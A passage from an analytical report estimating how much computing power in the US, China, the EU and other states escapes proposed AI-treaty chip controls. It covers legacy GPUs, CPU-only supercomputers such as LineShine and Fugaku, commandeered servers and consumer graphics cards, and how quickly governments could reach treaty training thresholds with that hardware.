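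The sales study gives a second estimate of China's share. Versions of Nvidia's chips made for China, such as the A800 variant of the A100, brought in about 15% of sales while exporting them was legal. During part of that period, China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Applying 15 to 20% to the A100 sales above gives China 105,000 to 220,000 chips, or 33,000 to 69,000 H100-equivalents.

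China's estimated share is smaller when based on sales figures than when based on clusters, partly because the sales figures leave out Chinese-made chips. A range of 15 to 30% covers both estimates. Resale across borders could make the true share higher or lower.

No comparable sales estimate exists for the V100, because Epoch AI's series starts in 2022. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips typically last three to six years, so most V100s have probably reached the end of their working lives. Owners also have a financial reason to retire them. By the database's power estimates, Meta's V100 cluster used about four times as much electricity per 16-bit operation as a cluster of H100s. A government preparing a prohibited training run might accept the higher electricity cost to use any V100s that had not been scrapped.

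Russia has none of the 18 large early clusters. Its best-documented legacy GPUs are in the five Yandex and Sberbank supercomputers on TOP500, which total about 0.07 EFLOP/s on Linpack. On similar machines, the 16-bit peak was 18 times the Linpack speed (Leonardo) and 23 times (Summit). At those ratios, the five Russian supercomputers would have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.3 to 1.6 EFLOP/s, a little more than JUWELS Booster alone.

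### A stockpile of consumer graphics cards

Consumer graphics cards use much the same technology as data-centre GPUs, but manufacturers sell them for gaming, at far lower prices. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, studied how many of these cards China could acquire for AI. IAPS simulated purchases up to 2035, reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts on distributed computing.

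The study concludes that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Its baseline scenario assumes legal imports too small to provoke tighter controls. A second scenario assumes massive investment and serves as an upper bound, because IAPS considers it implausible that the United States would let such purchases continue. In the third scenario, better enforcement cuts the number of cards by about a factor of three.

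IAPS estimates that a high-end consumer card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offers three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have sold for about $25,000 on average, so by this estimate a consumer card would cost less than $2,500 and a million of them less than $2.5 billion, before servers, networks and buildings.

The gap in price is larger than the gap in training speed. IAPS estimates that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. Consumer cards fall behind because they have lower peak speeds and slower memory. They also fit poorly into server racks, their drivers can cause problems, and Nvidia's driver licence prohibits using them in data centres. IAPS expects a determined engineering effort to overcome most of these practical obstacles.

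If each card trains a third as fast as an H100, a million cards equal about 330,000 H100s, or 330 EFLOP/s. That is 13% of the AI computing that China's ministry reported for September 2026, which fits IAPS's forecast that a stockpile would amount to a fifth or less of the computing power from China's own AI chips. A million cards is still a large amount by the standard of the proposed treaties. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take about 24 days to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4.

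IAPS wrote the study before OpenAI released GPT-5, and some of its comparisons are now out of date. IAPS wrote that leading models needed tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs, but several clusters now have 100,000 or more. IAPS also expected China's interest in consumer cards to depend on the supply of domestic AI chips, and that supply has since grown quickly.

The study's main limitation for comparing countries is that it models future purchases and does not estimate how many gaming cards are already in China or anywhere else. It cites news reports that Chinese workshops were adapting these cards for AI, in some cases by adding memory, and that resellers were stockpiling them.

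### Evidence on PCs and graphics cards in use

Several kinds of data could show where the existing cards are, but each covers a different group of people.

PC shipment figures count new machines by country. They over-represent countries and companies that replace computers often, and usually miss desktops that people assemble from parts, which are especially likely to contain a fast graphics card. Household surveys count the computers that families own, old and new, but leave out those in offices, schools and internet cafés, and rarely record graphics cards.

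The hardware survey run by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, identifies the graphics card in each participating machine, so it is a good guide to which models are in use. But it covers only people who play games and agree to take part. Almost all of them need reasonable graphics, while most office computers have no separate card. Steam publishes the results by users' language instead of their country, and a machine in an internet café may have many users.

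Volunteer computing projects such as Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, record the machines that people lend to them. The volunteers tend to be enthusiasts with good hardware and affordable electricity. Participation also rises and falls with publicity, so a country's total reflects interest in the project as much as the number of graphics cards there.

People used graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum until September 2022, when it changed to a system that needs no mining. Mining data over-represent places with cheap electricity and large commercial operators, and miners could disguise their location. How much a card could mine depended mostly on the speed of its memory, so the data are also a poor measure of how much arithmetic the cards could do. Many owners have since sold or moved their cards.

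None of these sources gives both the number and the speed of graphics cards in each country, so a national estimate has to combine them with assumptions.

### An estimate for the United States and China

The calculation multiplies three factors:

**capacity = PCs in use × share with a separate graphics card × 16-bit speed of a typical card**

The low and high values in the table are assumptions, set far enough apart that the true figures probably lie between them. The PC counts are based on populations of about 334 million and 1.43 billion.

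| | US, low | US, high | China, low | China, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs per person | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| PCs in use (millions) | 234 | 334 | 286 | 501 |
| Share with a separate card | 15% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Cards (millions) | 35 | 100 | 43 | 150 |
| Speed of a typical card (TFLOP/s) | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Capacity (EFLOP/s) | 350 | 5,000 | 430 | 7,500 |
| H100-equivalents (millions) | 0.35 | 5.1 | 0.43 | 7.6 |

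The low speed matches an old, inexpensive card without matrix units, and the high speed matches a fairly recent mid-range card. The cards in the IAPS study are several times faster, but few people own one.

The high totals are 14 to 17 times the low ones. Uncertainty about the speed of a typical card accounts for more than half of that spread in proportional terms, so better data on which models people own would improve the estimate more than a better count of PCs. The extremes are unlikely, because each requires all three factors to be at the same end of their ranges at once.

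The ratio of Chinese to American capacity is less uncertain than either country's total. If graphics cards are equally common and equally fast in both countries, China has between 0.9 and 2.1 times as much capacity as the United States. But Americans have higher incomes and may buy faster cards. If the average American card were twice as fast, the United States could be ahead, so it is unclear from this estimate which country has more.

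On paper, graphics cards could be the largest category of uncovered compute. The low estimate for China's graphics cards, 430,000 H100-equivalents, is near the top of the 200,000 to 460,000 range for all the country's general-purpose servers at the end of 2025.

PCs without a separate graphics card add much less. If each provides 0.5 TFLOP/s in FP32, the rate CAICT uses for ordinary notebooks, together they would provide about 80 to 140 EFLOP/s in the United States and 100 to 210 in China. These totals are similar to CAICT's 2023 figures for general-purpose servers, 179 EFLOP/s in the United States and 140 in China, but the PC totals are spread across hundreds of millions of machines.

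### From a national total to a usable machine

A government cannot use this capacity as it could use a supercomputer or a large data centre. The graphics cards in the estimate belong to tens of millions of people, so a government would need the owners' consent or have to seize the cards. Companies and schools can control many PCs centrally, but most of those machines have no separate graphics card.

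Memory is the next obstacle. Training requires storing the model's parameters, the corrections to them and other working values, which take about 16 bytes per parameter with a common training method. A model with 13 billion parameters, the size of Fugaku-LLM, needs around 208 GB, the combined memory of 26 graphics cards with 8 GB each, not counting memory for the data being processed. If the model is split among 26 homes, the machines have to exchange results constantly.

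Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Even if each home could hold the whole model, the machines would have to combine their corrections after every training step. The corrections for 13 billion parameters take up 26 GB in 16-bit numbers. Sending them once would take 8 seconds at 25 Gbit/s, the MIRI draft's threshold for a networked cluster, but almost three hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 Mbit/s. An ordinary training run has tens of thousands of steps, so the transfers alone could take decades.

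Researchers have developed ways to exchange results less often or in compressed form, which would shorten these times considerably. Even so, MIRI reports that model developers consider consumer internet connections too slow to be practical for training. The reason for the 1,280 GB memory rule is MIRI's concern about networks of sites that each have many cards, unlike homes with ordinary PCs.

Home computers are also unreliable. Owners switch them off, close their laptops or start playing a game. If 26 machines each held one part of a model and each was available 90% of the time, all 26 would be available at once only about 6% of the time. Spare copies would help, but would use up part of the capacity. Folding@home copes with interruptions because it can divide its work into pieces that different computers finish separately, whereas most training methods require the machines to stay synchronised.

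These losses multiply. If 1% of owners took part, their computers were available a third of the time, and the cards achieved 10% utilisation, a country would obtain one three-thousandth of its theoretical capacity. For the United States, the low estimate of 350 EFLOP/s would shrink to a sustained 0.12 EFLOP/s. All three figures are guesses, and the calculation assumes that programmers have overcome slow connections.

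Cards already in the same building are much easier to use. Internet cafés, animation studios and former cryptocurrency mines have many cards under one owner, with a local network and enough electricity. A hall of 160 gaming PCs with 8 GB cards has 1,280 GB of graphics memory, the level above which the amended MIRI draft requires registration. A stockpile like the one IAPS describes would be even more useful. One million cards would be 1 to 2% of the number estimated for China, but a single buyer could install them in data centres with fast links, which nobody can do with the rest.

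## A combined country table and its margins of error

The estimates for supercomputers, servers, GPUs and graphics cards use different units, dates and number formats. The table below converts them to peak speed at 16 bits, in EFLOP/s (1 EFLOP/s is about 1,010 H100s). Each cell has a low and a high value. "No estimate" means the evidence gives a minimum at best.

| Country or region | CPU-only supercomputers | Conventional servers | Legacy GPUs | PCs with graphics cards |
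|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.6–4.8 | 240–580 | 125–340 | 350–5,000 |
| China | 11–19 | 170–460 | 33–310 | 430–7,500 |
| European Union | 0.4–3.4 | 47–190 | 10–110 | 340–6,100 |
| – Germany | 0.2–1.2 | 14–64 | No estimate | 63–1,100 |
| – France | No estimate | 9–41 | No estimate | 51–920 |
| – Italy | No estimate | 3–14 | No estimate | 44–800 |
| Russia | No estimate | 6–32 | No estimate | 65–1,300 |
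| Japan | 2.3–3.4 | 19–70 | No estimate | 92–1,700 |
| United Kingdom | No estimate | 15–70 | No estimate | 52–930 |
| India | No estimate | 11–52 | No estimate | 65–2,200 |
| Rest of the world | 0.6–4.7 | 34–160 | No estimate | 320–13,000 |

The last column is by far the largest, but it consists of cards in tens of millions of homes. The first three columns cover hardware that mostly belongs to organisations, and they total 370–930 EFLOP/s for the United States, 210–790 for China and 57–300 for the European Union. The ends of those ranges are unlikely because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach them.

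### How each column is calculated

**CPU-only supercomputers.** The table counts LineShine at its 16-bit peak of 11 EFLOP/s and Fugaku at four times its FP64 peak, or 2.1 EFLOP/s, which is close to its measured mixed-precision speed of 2.0. For smaller machines, the calculation divides the Linpack speed by 0.75 to get the FP64 peak, then multiplies that by two to four to get the 16-bit peak. The division of these smaller machines among countries was a rough guess, so the low value halves each country's earlier estimate and the high value doubles it. China's high value also includes 6 EFLOP/s for the unlisted OceanLight. The European Union gets three-quarters of the European figure, and Germany gets a share proportional to its number of listed systems. The row for the rest of the world includes the countries outside the Union that are marked "no estimate".

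**Conventional servers.** CAICT's world total for 2023 was 497 EFLOPS in FP32. If it kept growing at the 16% a year seen between 2021 and 2023, it reached about 670 at the end of 2025. Each country gets its lowest and highest share from the methods already described:

- 36–43% for the United States
- 25–33% for China
- 7–14% for the European Union
- 3–5% for Japan

The shares for Germany, France, Italy, Britain and India are based only on server counts, so they could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The table gives the rest of the world 5–12%, roughly what remains after the other rows. The low value assumes that servers are no faster at 16 bits than in FP32, and the high value assumes that they are twice as fast.

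Two cells depart from this method. China's high value is 460 instead of 440, to include the estimate based on its official figures. Russia's range uses the earlier estimate of 6–16 EFLOPS in FP32 with no growth added, because sanctions have made it harder to replace servers.

The low values for legacy GPUs in the United States and China assume that only the A100s sold between February 2022 and January 2023 survive. Those A100s total 220 EFLOP/s worldwide, of which the United States has 57% and China 15%. The low value for Europe is the combined speed of its three large early clusters.

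The high values assume that owners have retired nothing. They combine a higher estimate of those A100 sales, 350 EFLOP/s, with the capacity of all AI servers sold in the six years to 2021. CAICT estimated the servers' capacity at 232 EFLOP/s in FP32, with 45% in China and 28% in the United States. The calculation doubles the CAICT total to convert it to 16-bit performance and assigns 14% of the combined capacity to the European Union. For individual states, only minimums are available: about 4 EFLOP/s for Leonardo in Italy, 1.2 for JUWELS Booster in Germany, and 1.3–1.6 for the five Russian clusters on TOP500.

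**PCs with graphics cards.** This estimate uses the same formula as the earlier one for the United States and China, and again assumes that 15–30% of PCs have a separate card and that a typical card runs at 10–50 TFLOP/s. It newly assumes 0.5–0.9 PCs per person in the European Union, Japan and Britain, 0.3–0.6 in Russia, 0.03–0.1 in India and 0.05–0.2 in the rest of the world. None of these per-person ratios comes from a survey.

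### Sources of error

Some errors raise or lower every country's figure by about the same factor, which changes the numbers in a column but not the order of the countries. Others affect only one country and can change its rank.

| Source of error | Part common to all countries | Part particular to one country |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Most server estimates rely on IDC's shipment data | Resale hides Russian purchases |
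| Performance per device | One average speed for all servers and one range for all graphics cards | American cloud companies may buy faster servers, and Chinese data centres use more domestic chips |
| Number format | The factor for converting FP32 to 16 bits | China's official totals changed format in 2025 |
| Age and retirement | An assumed service life of six years | Russian owners have reason to keep old machines |
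| Host against owner | Sales data and electricity data assign machines differently | Counting by owner moves capacity from the European Union to the United States |
| Undisclosed machines | Military and intelligence systems | Large Chinese supercomputers |
| Political reporting | Little effect on commercial shipment data | Chinese targets and subsidies reward high totals |

The number of servers is the best-known quantity here. For China, the highest of the three counts is only about 18% above the lowest.

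Performance per device is harder to estimate. CAICT reports that manufacturers shipped 21% fewer servers worldwide in 2023 than in 2022 but earned 12% more from them, so the average price rose by 42%. If some countries bought most of the expensive machines, a single average speed understates their capacity. China's AI capacity is hard to estimate for a separate reason. Tao reports that Chinese data centres with government support must now use only domestic chips, and must replace foreign ones in projects already under way. An official total may therefore rest on the rated speeds of chips that few outsiders have tested.

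The largest single errors come from comparing figures in different number formats. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (August 2025) presented a change from 90 EFLOPS (FP32) to 788 EFLOPS (FP16) in half a year as a significant increase.

The conversion for ordinary servers may also be too low. Since 2023, Intel's main server CPUs have included matrix units, as LineShine's LX2 does, and these make a processor many times faster at 16 bits than in FP32. CAICT puts Intel's share of data-centre CPUs in 2023 at 60%. If a quarter of a country's servers had such units and ran ten times as fast at 16 bits as in FP32, the average conversion factor would be 3.3 to 4 instead of 1 to 2, and the high value in the server column would double. Both inputs are illustrative, since no source gives the number of these servers by country.

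Age matters most for legacy GPUs. China's high estimate is more than nine times its low one, largely because nobody knows how many of the AI servers sold before 2022 are still running. The speed of those servers is also uncertain. CAICT's total for China works out to about 208 TFLOP/s in FP32 per AI server, while a server with eight V100s has 126 TFLOP/s on its ordinary FP32 units and 1,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Doubling CAICT's figure is a compromise, because many of the servers probably had fewer or slower cards.

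In a small country with many foreign-owned data centres, counting capacity by owner instead of by host can change the country's total by more than the other errors do. For the European Union as a whole, the earlier calculation moved about a quarter of server capacity to the United States, which is within the range in the table.

Undisclosed machines can change a ranking abruptly. China's share of listed TOP500 performance fell from 31.9% in November 2019, according to CDRinfo, to about 2% in mid-2025, then rose to 12.6% in November 2026, mostly because owners changed which machines they submitted. An unlisted American CPU machine as large as LineShine would put the United States level with China in the first column, though there is no evidence that one exists.

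Political reporting makes China's official totals more likely to be too high than too low, whereas the other errors have no known direction. This bias mainly affects figures for AI computing, which the table excludes except for legacy GPUs.

### How errors combine

Most of the estimates are products of several quantities, such as the number of devices and the speed of each, so it is convenient to express their errors as factors. If an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate.

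Consider a total that depends on three factors, uncertain by 1.5, 2 and 2. These inputs are illustrative. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the total would be wrong by 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6. But if the errors are independent, some will usually offset others. The usual rule takes the logarithm of each factor, squares them, adds the squares, and converts the square root of the sum back:

**combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)²)) = exp(1.06) ≈ 2.9**

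A comparison between two countries can be more reliable than their separate totals suggest. If each total is uncertain by a factor of 2.9 and the two have no errors in common, the sum of squares doubles and the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of about 4.5. But if an input uncertain by a factor of 2, such as the speed of an average server, has the same unknown value in both countries, it cancels when one total is divided by the other. The uncertainty of the ratio then falls to a factor of about 3.1.

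The same rule narrows the ranges for graphics cards, which were calculated by multiplying the extremes of three inputs. For the United States, the inputs are uncertain by factors of 1.2 (PCs per person), 1.4 (share of PCs with a card) and 2.2 (speed of a card) around their midpoints. Under the rule, their combined uncertainty is a factor of 2.4 instead of 3.8, so the likely range is 540–3,200 EFLOP/s instead of 350–5,000. For China, the likely range is 720–4,500 EFLOP/s.

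Cancellation matters most for servers. Going by the table alone, the ratio of American to Chinese server capacity could be anywhere from 0.5 (240 ÷ 460) to 3.4 (580 ÷ 170). But the world total, the growth since 2023 and the 16-bit conversion are common to both countries. Dividing the shares within each method removes them:

| Method | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2023 | 36% | 28% | 1.3 |
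| Electricity of conventional servers, 2024 | 36–40% | 25–28% | 1.3–1.6 |
| Sales without AI servers, early 2026 | 38% | 33% | 1.2 |
| Installed servers | 43% | 27% | 1.6 |

All four methods put the United States ahead of China, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. Errors common to both countries' estimates do not fully cancel in this ratio, because American and Chinese servers do not have exactly the same mix of processors. Averaging the methods would not remove any error in the IDC data, which all four use.

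### Where separate estimates exist

The margins in the table are partly judgement. Comparing separate estimates of the same quantity shows whether they are wide enough.

| Quantity | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's non-AI capacity, end of 2024 (FP32) | 176 EFLOPS | 190 EFLOPS | 1.1 |
| American share of conventional servers | 36% | 43% | 1.2 |
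| China's AI capacity, end of 2025 (16-bit) | about 1,000 EFLOP/s | 1,590 EFLOP/s | 1.6 |
| Japan's share of conventional servers | 2.8% | 5.2% | 1.9 |
| China's capacity of all kinds, 2023 (FP32) | 230 EFLOPS | 435 EFLOPS | 1.9 |
| EU share of conventional servers | 7% | 14% | 2.0 |
| American share of older AI hardware | 28% | 61% | 2.2 |
| China's data-centre electricity, various years | 74 TWh | 200 TWh | 2.7 |
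| China's share of world AI computing, 2023–2025 | 5% | 33% | 6 |

The estimates that agree most closely, those for China's non-AI capacity, are also the least independent of each other. CAICT and the ministry disagree much more about total capacity, which includes AI hardware, and the gap has widened as AI hardware has grown. CAICT's total was 1.4 times the ministry's in 2021 and 1.9 times in 2023.

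The two estimates of China's AI capacity are more independent. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the higher one, which comes from the government's National Data Administration. The lower one follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates chip sales and assigns the chips to owners. It estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and that Chinese companies own just over 5%. That implies a world total of about 20 million and a Chinese total of just over 1 million, or around 1,000 EFLOP/s. IDC had forecast almost the same amount, 1,037 EFLOP/s.

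Some of the remaining gap exists because Epoch AI counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei for China, and leaves out smuggled ones. It cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped over 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. If that is about right, a year of smuggling at that rate would add at most about 10% to China's total.

The estimates of China's share differ by a factor of six, even though the estimates of its capacity differ by a factor of only 1.6. CAICT's 33% is for 2023 and Epoch AI's 5% is for the end of 2025, and American companies bought enormous numbers of chips in between. The methods also differ. A share depends on every other country's capacity as well as China's, so a fairly good estimate of China's hardware can still produce a badly wrong percentage.

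Sources also disagree about older AI hardware. China leads in CAICT's figures for AI servers, where the United States has 28%, but the United States leads among the large early clusters in Epoch AI's database, with 57–61%. CAICT includes small installations that Epoch AI would miss, but it may overstate the speed of Chinese servers. It is unclear which country has more legacy GPUs, although the values in the table put the United States ahead.

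China could rank above the United States in servers if the highest estimate of its data-centre electricity use is right. That estimate is the 200 TWh implied by the State Grid institute's projection, which is more than the IEA's 2024 figure for the United States, but the institute probably used a broader definition of a data centre.

### Published margins of error

Few publishers of national totals give a margin of error. CAICT reports China's 2023 capacity as 140.4 EFLOPS for general-purpose computing and 289.4 EFLOPS for AI, a precision of well under 1%, but gives no range for either. The comparison with the ministry's total suggests that an error of tens of per cent is realistic.

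Epoch AI puts the capacity of Google's own AI chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, or a factor of about 1.2 each way. That estimate covers one company with a few chip models, detailed accounts and large, visible data centres. Ordinary servers have thousands of owners and many models, so a national estimate of their capacity with a narrower margin would be hard to believe.

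Between two editions of its report on China, IDC raised its forecast of annual growth from 33.9% to 46.2% for AI computing and from 16.6% to 18.8% for general-purpose computing. From the same starting point, the revision raises capacity after five years by 55% for AI computing but only 10% for general-purpose computing. Extrapolating the server column by two years therefore adds little error compared with the conversion to 16 bits.

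*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, uses investment value as a proxy for computing capacity. It lists this assumption among those that future work should test, and notes that some projects have no identified operator. Its data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

Epoch AI rates how likely each cluster in its database is to exist in roughly the form described, and warns that country shares may change dramatically. When Balci compiled his supercomputer totals, he judged that the public list dramatically understated China's real capacity, and LineShine's debut a few months later confirmed this.

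### Which comparisons hold

The estimates for conventional servers in the largest economies have the right order of magnitude. The United States and China each have hundreds of EFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and the European Union has around a hundred. Matrix units in newer CPUs might double or triple these figures, but no plausible error would reduce them tenfold.

The broad ranking for servers also holds, with the United States first, China second and the European Union third. Even with the lowest estimate of China's share (25%) and the highest of the European Union's (14%), China has nearly twice as much. The American lead over China is less secure. The United States has 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as China, although counting by owner would widen the gap. Public evidence clearly shows that China leads in CPU-only supercomputers, but that lead depends entirely on LineShine.

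For graphics cards, the ranges for the United States, China and the European Union overlap almost completely, so the table does not rank them. It shows that each probably has more theoretical capacity in graphics cards than in ordinary servers.

Exact percentages are unreliable. An estimate that the United States has 36% of the world's servers is compatible with a true figure of 43%, and a change of two or three points from one year to the next may be only noise. Shares of all computing are even less reliable, because that total depends on AI hardware, the fastest-growing and most disputed category.

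The ranks of middle-sized states are also uncertain. Britain comes behind Japan, Germany and Canada in CAICT's ranking for 2020 but ahead of all three in Omdia's count of servers. CAICT's ranking includes AI hardware, which explains some of the difference. But the ranges in the table for Britain, Germany, Japan, India and France overlap so much that any order among them is possible.

Russia's server range of 6–32 EFLOP/s overlaps with those of Italy, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and India, so its exact rank is unknown. But even its highest value is less than a fifth of China's lowest.

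## Which single states hold enough to exceed a training limit

A government could carry out a prohibited training run only on machines that it can commandeer, connect and keep on one job for weeks, and these are a small part of the national total. This section counts a state as exceeding a training limit if uncovered hardware under its government's direction would reach that limit within a year. The one-year cut-off is arbitrary, so the section also lists running times.

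### What a government can direct to one run

State supercomputers are the easiest to use. Their staff already run jobs that fill most of a machine, and a ministry that funds a computing centre can order it to change its schedule.

A government can requisition commercial servers or instruct a state-owned company to hand them over, but the owners' customers then lose their service. The servers are also spread across many buildings, on networks that their owners built for thousands of separate jobs.

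If privately owned graphics cards in the United States sustained 0.12 EFLOP/s, as guessed earlier, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 96 days. That guess assumes some 350,000 owners would be willing to take part, so the answers below do not rely on private devices.

### LineShine

China's LineShine is the only large CPU-only machine with a published training rate from a run across nearly the whole system. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes that run, which was mentioned earlier. In 16-bit arithmetic, it sustained 1.54 EFLOP/s, or 15.7% of the theoretical peak. The paper's higher figure of 2.16 EFLOP/s leaves out communication and data loading, so it doesn't show how long a run would take.

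| Limit or model | Training FLOP | Time on LineShine at 1.54 EFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10^22 | 1.8 hours |
| MIRI draft, prohibition on post-training | 10^23 | 18 hours |
| MIRI draft, prohibition on training | 10^24 | 7.5 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, prohibition | 10^25 | 75 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | about 150 days |
| For comparison | 10^26 | about 2 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | about 10 years |
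| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre, prohibition | 10^27 | about 21 years |

This rate may not carry over to a language model. Zhang and colleagues timed twenty training steps and averaged the last ten. At the published speed a step takes about six seconds, so the twenty steps took roughly two minutes. Of the jobs for which Dongarra gives a duration, the longest that used most of the machine was a 22.6-hour search for drug candidates. A run of 150 days would also lose time to hardware failures and restarts.

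Zhang and colleagues also used a larger batch than the language-model runs they list for comparison, at 252 million tokens per step against 4 to 20 million. With a batch of 20 million, each node would have about a twelfth of the work per step but the same volume of corrections to exchange. For a model of this size, the exchange takes at least a tenth of a second at the network's rated speed, which is about 2% of a six-second step but would be a fifth of a half-second step.

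The model was also small, at 6.3 billion parameters. Training it to 10^24 FLOP would take about 26 trillion tokens, 70 times as many as Fugaku-LLM used. A developer would more likely train a bigger model on less data. But a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,100 GB of memory to store its training values, nearly twice what a LineShine node has, so programmers would have to split it across nodes. The largest model that Zhang and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters, and it ran out of memory until they reorganised how the software used memory.

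The results also depended on a lot of engineering. On a single node, the engineering team cut the time per step from 51.3 seconds to 5.0, mostly by rewriting the core routines for the processor's matrix units and placing data in the right kind of memory. A government that took over such a machine without a similar team might get a tenth of the speed. LineShine would then need about 75 days to reach 10^24 and about four years to reach 2 × 10^25.

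### The largest uncovered machines in other states

**Japan.** Fujitsu, which built Fugaku, gives its 16-bit peak as 1.95 to 2.15 EFLOP/s. At LineShine's utilisation, Fugaku would sustain 0.34 EFLOP/s and reach 10^24 FLOP in 34 days. In a planning calculation, Fujitsu (2025) assumed that each node could run at half its FP32 peak, at which rate the whole machine would take 22 days. But Zhang and colleagues report that a cosmology model trained on 16,384 processors of the same type achieved only about 2% utilisation, and at that rate Fugaku would need a year and a half.

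The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) suggested that all of Fugaku could train a model of 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the MIRI ceiling. The whole machine is 11.5 times the size of the part used to train Fugaku-LLM, and the estimate multiplies both that model's parameters and its tokens by this ratio. The run would therefore need 132 times as much computation as the original and last 11.5 times as long.

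**The United States.** No American CPU-only machine is known to come close to LineShine. The Next Platform calculated that in November 2025, before LineShine was listed, CPU-only systems had 13.8% of the ranking's 22.16 EFLOP/s of FP64 peak, or about 3.1 EFLOP/s. Without Fugaku and TaihuLight, the remaining CPU-only systems worldwide had 2.4 EFLOP/s. If they are two to four times as fast at 16-bit precision and match LineShine's utilisation, they would together sustain 0.75 to 1.5 EFLOP/s, at most about as much as LineShine alone.

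On the same assumptions, a CPU-only machine at rank 100 would need 1.7 to 3.3 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To reach it in one year, a machine would need a Linpack speed of roughly 40 to 75 PFLOP/s. American agencies may own one or two machines that fast.

The set of states that could exceed the limit changes if a treaty's chip list omits older GPUs. Microsoft's A100 cluster, built for the GPT-4 training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would sustain 2.3 EFLOP/s at 30% utilisation if it still exists. The 30% figure looks cautious, because the A100 runs that Zhang and colleagues list reached 36 to 55%.

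No single government controls the European Union's machines, so this section considers each member separately. LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy are EuroHPC machines, which Balci describes as shared infrastructure funded by many countries. A host country could seize its machine, but its partners would lose their share. If Italy could direct only half of Leonardo, a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations would take slightly more than a year instead of about 190 days.

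Italy also has Eni's HPC6, which uses the same AMD chips as LUMI and is faster on Linpack, so HPC6 could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week without involving another government. Germany's JUWELS Booster belongs to a national research centre but is much smaller.

Russia's five Yandex and Sberbank clusters would together take 24 to 30 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation. A single cluster of average speed among the five would take four to five months.

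| Machine | State | Uncovered if the treaty omits | Sustained EFLOP/s | 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | CPUs | 1.54 | 7.5 days | 150 days | 10 years |
| OceanLight (unlisted) | China | CPUs | 0.5–0.9 | 12–25 days | 8–16 months | 17–34 years |
| Fugaku | Japan | CPUs | 0.34 | 34 days | 1.9 years | 47 years |
| CPU machine at rank 100 | Any | CPUs | 0.01–0.02 | 1.7–3.3 years | Decades | Centuries |
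| Microsoft A100 cluster | United States | Older GPUs | 2.3 | 5 days | 99 days | 7 years |
| LUMI | Finland | Older GPUs | 1.4 | 8 days | 160 days | 11 years |
| Leonardo | Italy | Older GPUs | 1.2 | 10 days | 190 days | 13 years |
| JUWELS Booster | Germany | Older GPUs | 0.36 | 32 days | 1.8 years | 44 years |
| Five clusters combined | Russia | Older GPUs | 0.4–0.5 | 24–30 days | 1.3–1.6 years | 33–41 years |

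Only LineShine's rate is a measurement. The others apply LineShine's utilisation to CPUs and 30% to GPUs.

### Commandeered servers

A state without a suitable supercomputer could use ordinary servers. Nobody has published a training run on tens of thousands of them, so this estimate assumes 5% utilisation, which is between the cosmology model's 2% and LineShine's 15.7%. At that rate, a server with a 16-bit peak of 10 TFLOP/s contributes 0.5 TFLOP/s. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year would take about 63,000 servers, 2 × 10^25 would take about 1.3 million, and 5 × 10^26 would take about 32 million.

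| State | Installed servers (millions) | Share needed for 10^24 | Share needed for 2 × 10^25 | Share needed for 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.4 | 0.2% | 4% | 95% |
| China | 21.2 | 0.3% | 6% | More than all |
| United Kingdom | 2.7 | 2% | 47% | More than all |
| Germany | 2.5 | 3% | 51% | More than all |
| Japan | 2.2 | 3% | 58% | More than all |
| India | 2.0 | 3% | 63% | More than all |
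| France | 1.6 | 4% | 79% | More than all |
| Russia | 0.9–2.5 | 3–7% | 51% to more than all | More than all |
| Italy | 0.55 | 12% | More than all | More than all |

Most large economies could probably give up 2 to 4% of their servers for a year without serious damage. It is less certain that those servers could work together. American data centres in the directory average about 6,000 servers each, so 63,000 would fill about ten of them, although one large cloud campus may have that many. In Europe, Amazon, Microsoft or Google often owns such a campus and could refuse to operate it.

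For a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the United States would have to link about 200 average data centres. No published result suggests that training would work across so many sites of ordinary servers, even though they seem to be a manageable share of the country's capacity.

### Which states pass at each limit

The next table combines the two approaches. "Yes" means that one machine or a small group of clusters would be enough to exceed the limit. "Servers" means that the state would have to take over tens of thousands of ordinary servers.

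| State | 10^24, CPUs uncovered | 10^24, older GPUs also uncovered | 2 × 10^25, CPUs uncovered | 2 × 10^25, older GPUs also uncovered | 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
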